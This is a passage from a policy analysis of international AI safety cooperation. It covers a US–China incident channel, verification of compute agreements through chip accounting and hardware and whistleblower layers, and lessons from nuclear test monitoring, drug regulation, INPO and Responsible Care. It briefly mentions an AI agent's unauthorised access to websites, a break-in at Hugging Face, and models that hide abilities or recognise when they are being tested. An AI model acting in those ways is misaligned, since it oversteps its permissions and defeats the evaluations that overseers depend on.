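The incident channel is the most practical part of the arrangement, but it first needs domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical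 or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's criterion but might not meet Chan's.

No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53 does, but it covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The US government could therefore promise to warn China about an incident that no American company had to report to it. The binding rule would have to come before the international cooperation, instead of developing from shared practice.

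On Abbott and colleagues' scale, all three arrangements rate low.

| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | None; leaders urge companies and other governments to act | Low; no thresholds or dates | None yet; the UN institution is only a proposal |
| Paris call | Low; "we commit", but with no legal duty | Low to moderate; a standard format and a repository, but no deadlines | Low; national authorities keep their existing powers, and signatories will study an international mechanism |
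| US–China dialogue | Low; a promise to talk and to open a channel | Low; no announced threshold for a warning | None; the two governments deal with each other directly |

### Why a shared test is not enough

Suppose two rival countries agree that neither will widely deploy a model that helps people make biological weapons, and that both will use the same test. One country presents a model, and it passes. The other country still does not know whether this is the model in use, because engineers could have trained it further after the test. It also does not know whether a more dangerous model is running in an undeclared data centre. Inspectors could settle both questions if they had full access to the models, code and data centres, but then they could also steal the models.

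These problems matter more between states than between companies under one government, because no regulator has authority over states. When one state breaks an agreement, the usual penalty is that the other stops complying too, but it can respond this way only if it discovers the breach. A state that cannot check whether its rival is complying may decide not to restrain itself at all.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checks on declared and undeclared computing. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the test results are genuine. For undeclared work, they must account for the use of all known data centres and look for hidden ones. The proposals cover only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so that inspectors can leave smaller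 projects alone. The proposals would therefore do little about a criminal group that runs a stolen model on a few machines, which is close to the danger Bessent mentioned first.

In a simplified example of the accounting, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 1 million chip-days available over 100 days. If its operator declares 500,000 for training a model and 200,000 for serving customers, 300,000 remain unexplained, enough to run 3,000 chips for the whole period. Power meters could help show whether those chips were idle.

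The operator might hide the gap by claiming that the training took 800,000 chip-days. To check this, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen pieces of the training and compare the results with the operator's records. If the records were false for 5% of the pieces, checking 60 pieces would give inspectors a 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false record. Inspectors could do this on a small computer cluster that both countries had secured, so that the model never left it and they learned only whether the records matched.

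That calculation assumes that a false piece always looks false. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool such partial checks is an unsolved problem. Honest repeated runs of the same model can also give slightly different outputs, and inspectors would have to distinguish these differences from cheating.

### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. They think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses.

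| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips record traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | A country may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Suitable taps and methods of analysis still need development |
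| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical measurements with declared computing and repeat some of it | Operators may be able to fake records or tamper with equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie without detection |
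| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The three layers that rely on people are closest to ready. States have used all of them for other purposes, and Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as ready to implement. Satellite images could supplement them. The three hardware layers would probably be open to evasion until researchers made substantial progress, although some chips already contain security features that could help.

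The whistleblower channels that governments plan under the Paris call are among its more useful terms for verification. But a channel that protects an employee who reports a company may not protect her if she reports her own government for cheating.

Baker and colleagues' assessment is encouraging but tentative. It is a working paper without formal peer review, based on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but many of the devices have not been built or stress-tested. They also warn that verification could leak secrets or concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Verification can only establish that a country followed a technical rule, so it will not reveal a danger that the agreed test misses.

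### Should rivals work together on testing?

Supporters of cooperation see test methods as an easy place to start. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel, the council's Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, VOA reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, goes further and proposes coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence, and coordinated verification so that others can check whether developers and governments keep their commitments.

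One report's assessment of 24 countries suggests why methods alone would not be enough. Most countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report leaves out military uses of AI, where rivals have the most reason to distrust each other.

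Some experts already work across the divide. The report's contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, two of the four civil society signatories of the Paris call. This is a modest version of the expert community that Haas described. It may help governments agree on what counts as a valid test, but there is no sign yet that it has changed which obligations either government will accept.

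Sceptics worry that cooperation would give too much away. According to VOA, Trump has made clear he does not want the United States to share its technological lead. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. McGuire says China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, and he thinks September's limited results may be near the most the relationship allows. The tests themselves can be sensitive, since a good set of hacking tasks shows what its makers know about breaking into systems, and the scores show how advanced a country's models are.

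The objection that sharing could help a rival militarily is much stronger for tasks and scores than for procedures. Advice on keeping logs or tuning prompts would give a rival little such help. Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices, which suggests he meant procedures. Neither side would give up much in such an exchange, so it would prove little about their willingness to accept limits.

Talks can also become an excuse for doing nothing else. Martin-Bariteau made a similar complaint about Canada, where he thinks voluntary declarations have replaced serious regulation. Baker and colleagues observe that American and Chinese lawmakers both seemed to retreat from stricter rules for fear of falling behind the other country. Friendly statements alone would not reduce that fear, but verification could, by giving each government evidence that the other was not exploiting its caution.

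The United States and China may both have a commercial reason to try verification. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, an earlier report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) for the World Internet Conference, criticises export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could replace some of its sweeping bans with narrower limits, and American companies could sell more. China would gain chips, but it would have to let the United States, a rival, gather information by monitoring some of its data centres. A small pilot at one site in each country would test the equipment and show whether either government would accept inspection.

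## How technical cooperation fared in other industries

At least once, governments have tried out verification before agreeing to any limits. Seismologists spent nearly two decades testing ways to detect secret nuclear explosions before diplomats began negotiating a complete ban. Drug companies, nuclear utilities and chemical manufacturers have also worked together for decades on safety tests, inspections or codes. All four efforts lasted, but only drug companies and nuclear utilities could lose the right to sell a product or run a plant if they fell short.

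### Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether anyone could verify a ban on underground nuclear tests. A country might muffle the signal, for instance by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Estimates of the equipment needed also varied. Console (2025) reports in *The GSE Story* that Britain proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land in 1958, each with about ten seismic sensors, while a Stockholm peace research institute suggested in 1969 that 50 to 100 high-quality stations could monitor underground tests effectively.

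Sweden proposed that experts work on the technical questions while the political dispute over a nuclear test ban continued. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, made up mostly of seismologists, on 22 July 1976. The group had held 32 formal sessions by August 1991 (Conference on Disarmament, 1991), but governments had still not begun to negotiate the treaty.

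The group's work depended on sharing data because one station cannot locate an explosion. An explosion sends out fast and slow waves, and a station can work out how far away the explosion was from the gap between their arrivals. That places it somewhere on a circle around the station, and readings from stations in other places narrow it to a single point. The group ran large trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995, in which many countries sent their readings to common data centres.

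Governments chose the group's members, and the group reported to the conference that later negotiated the treaty. When negotiations opened in 1994, diplomats could use the group's results and follow the third trial as it ran. During the talks, *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) drew lessons from that trial for the treaty's monitoring system. Some of the experts then helped build the system. Svein Mykkeltveit, who had led planning for the third trial, worked on verification for the treaty's organisation from 1997 to 2019, according to NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute.

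The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. NORSAR (2025) reports that the treaty's monitoring network now has about 300 stations and detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. But the treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and some of them, including the United States and China, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty enters into force, no country can demand an inspection at the site of a suspected explosion.

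The seismologists had worked for 18 years before negotiations began, so their agreement on methods wasn't enough to start the talks. The end of the Cold War and a pause in testing by several nuclear powers explain the timing better. The seismologists' influence is easier to see in the treaty's monitoring system, because they had already tried out the seismic part of it.

AI testers lack two advantages that the seismologists had. Seismic waves cross borders, so a station in Norway can record an explosion in another country without permission, whereas a tester usually needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model. The physics of seismic waves also stayed the same throughout the group's 20 years of work, whereas AI models change. A muffled explosion is a little like a model that hides an ability during a test, but a model may also learn to recognise when it is being tested.

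### Drug companies and their regulators

Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Many countries then required more evidence before a company could sell a drug, but their requirements differed, so companies often repeated similar studies for different regulators. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) to agree on common test guidelines.

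Regulators disagreed, for example, about how long companies should give a drug to dogs and other non-rodents to look for slow-developing harm. Some accepted six months and others wanted twelve, so companies partly duplicated their studies. A 1998 guideline set the period at nine months for most drugs. The figure was probably a compromise as well as a scientific judgement, but it let a company run one study for all three regions.

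Experts from drug companies and regulators draft each guideline together. Regulators then consult the public, and they alone adopt the final text, which each regulator puts into effect under its own country's law. In the United States, such guidelines are formally non-binding, and a company may use another method. But it has to persuade the Food and Drug Administration that the method is good enough, and the agency can keep the drug off the market.

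The ICH has lasted for more than 35 years and now has more than 20 members. Everyone gains from a common test, as in the coordination game between two developers. If three regulators each require their own $2 million study, a company pays $6 million. One shared study saves it $4 million, even if the test is just as strict. Companies also want shorter, cheaper tests, which is a good reason to leave the final decision to regulators.

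National laws already required drug companies to get their products approved when the ICH was founded, so its guidelines took practical effect once regulators began using them to judge applications. American AI developers do not need a comparable licence, so regulators have no approval decision in which to use a shared AI test. Drug testing also takes years, which gives regulators time to write a guideline before the products it covers reach the market, whereas an AI developer may release several models in that time.

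### Nuclear inspections after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, the core of a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. In October, a presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to stricter federal rules. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees treats the change that followed as a surprising success of self-regulation. The title refers to the risk that another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all the utilities.

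The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and up to two more weeks writing and reviewing its findings. About a third of the team worked for INPO permanently, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only.

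The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president read the grades aloud to the utilities' chief executives in a closed meeting, where any executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it. A 5 led to a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. INPO could also afford good inspectors. It paid salaries comparable to the industry's, and its 2010 budget was $99 million, about ten times the 2026 budget of the US government's AI testing center.

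The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had no legal authority over the utilities, and its agreements with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were not legally binding, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Two outside bodies gave INPO's findings force: the NRC, which licensed the plants and could shut them down, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by the utilities.

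NEIL charged lower premiums for sites with good grades. It also required utilities to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. According to the oil spill commission, NEIL's board would quickly have discussed ending coverage for a utility that left INPO, though none ever did. The founders had planned to link insurance to INPO from the beginning, as Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* reported soon after INPO's launch.

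The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how INPO's inspectors and the regulator, the NRC, could work together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response and scheduled more inspections and meetings. It could not close the plant itself, but its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

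The nuclear case also contains some evidence that private inspections can displace public ones. The NRC increased its special inspections of plant management from three in 1979 to ten in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections, and the NRC still carried out thousands of routine ones. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities. The loss was small, since the NRC issued about 180 notices in the same period, but the public did not see INPO's warnings because INPO kept its reports confidential.

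INPO's officials defended the secrecy because they thought that if the public could read the reports, utilities would be less candid and would aim to meet minimum requirements instead of trying to do better. The NRC's resident inspectors had to read the reports but could not keep them or base regulatory action on them, so they had to build any case against a utility from their own evidence.

By 2011 the nuclear power industry had fewer emergency reactor shutdowns than in the 1980s and had greatly reduced workers' exposure to radiation. The oil spill commission credits INPO with part of the improvement. INPO's share is hard to measure because a more demanding regulator was also at work in those years.

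As with nuclear utilities, an accident at one AI developer can bring regulation for all of them. But AI developers compete far more directly. Utilities had little to fear from an inspector who worked for another utility, because regulation limited competition between them. AI developers guard their unreleased models from one another, so they would need independent staff for most of the work that INPO gave to employees of other utilities.

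### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The public blamed the whole industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. The programme's six codes set out more than 100 management practices, on subjects from preventing pollution to preparing for emergencies.

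The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. A company had to reduce waste continuously, for example, but it chose the amount and could start with office paper. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive, but no outsider had to check them. The association could expel members, but it had not expelled any over the programme by 2000, when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They attribute this caution partly to antitrust rules, which often limit how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

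King and Lenox used emissions reports that federal law required from chemical plants. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so they could compare members with non-members before and after the programme began. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Most were large, and together they owned about a third of the plants.

To compare different chemicals, the researchers divided the pounds of each chemical released by the amount at which the government required companies to report a spill. A plant that released 10 pounds of a chemical with a one-pound threshold would score 10, while one that released 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, which has a 5,000-pound threshold, would score 2. For each year, they added up each plant's scores for 246 chemicals and estimated how much a plant of its size and branch of the industry would normally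 emit that year. Each plant's performance was the difference between its actual and expected emissions. The researchers averaged these differences across a company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how much the company improved each year.

Companies with worse emissions than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to belong to the programme. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis compared each company with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between companies, and showed no significant effect. It relied only on companies that joined or left after 1990, so it is a weak test. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that membership did not speed it up.

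The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members of Responsible Care improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. Someone who looked only at the industry total could easily miss this difference and credit the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Membership can also hide careless companies by making them look like careful ones, and if an accident leads to a lawsuit, a company can use its membership as evidence that it followed common practice.

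The programme was meant to reduce accidents as well as emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents. By contrast, a similar analysis of pollution in the same years estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16%. Companies may have put more effort into preventing accidents because an explosion is expensive for the plant's owner, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours.

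King and Lenox thought that such a programme might need informed outsiders with the power to impose sanctions in order to work. The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which let other researchers test whether it helped. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied data from 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

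An auditor can confirm that a chemical company follows the required practices even if its emissions stay the same, because the company sets its own targets. The external audits promised in the White House accord could have the same weakness if each developer sets its own targets. The findings do not rule out that audits are effective when auditors apply a demanding standard or when a regulator acts on their reports, as in the nuclear industry.

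The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is still running. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It does not compare members with non-members, so readers cannot tell whether the programme caused the reduction.

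Researchers could find these weaknesses because chemical plants had to publish their emissions. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI is one of them, because no law requires every developer to report the same measurements each year. If a voluntary programme for AI failed in the same way, outsiders might not be able to tell.

### What made cooperation last and what made it bind

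The table compares the four cases with frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| | Seismic group | ICH | INPO | Responsible Care | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretariat | Not of its own; the treaty's organisation has one | Yes | Yes, with about 400 staff in 2011 | Yes, within the trade association | No single one; the Frontier Model Forum and the institutes' network work separately |
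| Regulator present from the start | No regulator over states, but governments took part | Yes, as a member | Yes, alongside INPO | Not in the programme | Mostly by agreement |
| Sanctions | None while the treaty is not in force | Refusal to approve a drug | Shutdown by the NRC | Expulsion, unused when King and Lenox wrote | Fines in some places; the EU can also restrict a model |
| Insurance or customer pressure | None | Companies need approval to reach customers | Higher premiums or loss of insurance | Public reputation | Little so far |
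| Stable measurement | Yes | Mostly | Fairly stable, but partly based on judgement | Yes for emissions, though the codes set no targets | No |
| Triggering accident | None | Thalidomide led to the drug laws; duplicated tests led to the ICH | Three Mile Island | Bhopal | None for the first joint tests; the 2026 break-ins prompted later steps |

Cooperation lasted where participants benefited from it and gave up little. Governments could stay in the seismic group without accepting a test ban. Drug companies saved money on duplicate studies, and chemical companies could present themselves as responsible. Permanent staff helped keep the work going between meetings, but the seismic group worked for 20 years without its own secretariat because the conference in Geneva kept renewing its mandate.

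How long cooperation lasts is therefore a poor guide to whether it restrains anyone. Responsible Care lasted at least as well as the ICH, but King and Lenox found no sign that it made members cut emissions faster. The network of AI safety institutes could likewise meet for decades and improve its test methods without affecting any model release.

In the drug and nuclear cases, cooperation became binding because regulators could stop a company from doing business. That power came from laws that predated the cooperation. The United States already licensed nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, and governments already controlled the sale of drugs before the ICH. Joint technical work gave regulators better tests or information. In none of the four cases did technical cooperation create the power to stop a company where it didn't already exist. The test ban comes closest, because seismologists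 prepared much of the system for enforcing a new duty, but that duty is still not fully in force.

An insurer can supply some of this pressure without being a regulator. A utility that left INPO to escape criticism would have put its insurance at risk, much as a broker who leaves FINRA gives up the right to trade. Insurers could put similar pressure on AI developers if developers could not operate without coverage, but they would need safety grades they trusted and a rough estimate of what an accident might cost. INPO had the advantage of inspecting plants that changed slowly and whose main dangers were already known.

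Making a standard binding does not help much if the standard is weak. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill describes how the US Interior Department turned safety standards written by the American Petroleum Institute into formal regulations. The institute was also the industry's main lobbyist, and a representative told the commission that its standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily meet. Before the spill, there were no meaningful federal rules on testing the cement that seals a well. A regulator would run a similar risk if it copied standards from the Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without checking them.

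King reaches similar conclusions about self-regulation. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports his finding that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, evaluate compliance impartially and give members a place to negotiate new rules. The studies of certification suggest that impartial evaluation is not enough without outside pressure.

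### What four cases can say about AI

These four cases are well known partly because they lasted, and they are too few to show which feature caused which result. INPO had a regulator, an insurer, a small membership and limited competition, so its record cannot show how well it would have worked without any one of them. Three also began after a disaster or in a field shaped by one, which makes it hard to separate the effects of cooperation from those of public fear.

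A fairer sample would include more failures, such as two that the oil spill commission mentions. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission set up a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. It ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and its chairman called it "fundamentally flawed". In the second case, electric utilities offered a voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. Political opposition had already blocked regulation of coal ash, so the voluntary plan may have filled in for missing rules more than it prevented them.

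Speed is the clearest difference between these cases and AI. The seismologists had 20 years, and INPO could wait two years between inspections because a reactor changes little in that time. A leading AI model may be obsolete within two years. But INPO also judged how people ran the plant, including their training, maintenance and response to earlier mistakes. These practices change more slowly than a model's test scores. Evaluators inside AI companies could therefore assess how a developer monitors its agents and responds to warnings, and repeat only the model tests for each release.

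INPO's record suggests that evaluators can be effective without publishing everything. Closed meetings may have made the utilities more candid, and the chief executives still felt pressure from their peers. But the regulator's inspectors could read INPO's reports and check the plants in person. In most places, no regulator has the right to read the unredacted versions of METR's reports on AI developers. If AI companies want the confidentiality that utilities had, it would be reasonable to require them to give a regulator the full text.

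The small number of leading developers could make cooperation easier. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may value a shared benefit enough to contribute more than their share. INPO's members were also few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. Each leading AI developer has a similar interest in preventing an accident that would damage them all, and would quickly notice if another stopped taking part.

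But one company's refusal also does more damage in a small group. If one of 180 chemical manufacturers ignored a code, the others could keep following it with little loss. If one of six AI developers releases a model that the others have held back, it may take many of their customers. A nuclear utility had less to gain from refusing to cooperate because its rivals' customers could not easily switch to it, and because it would have needed the regulator's permission to run its plant.
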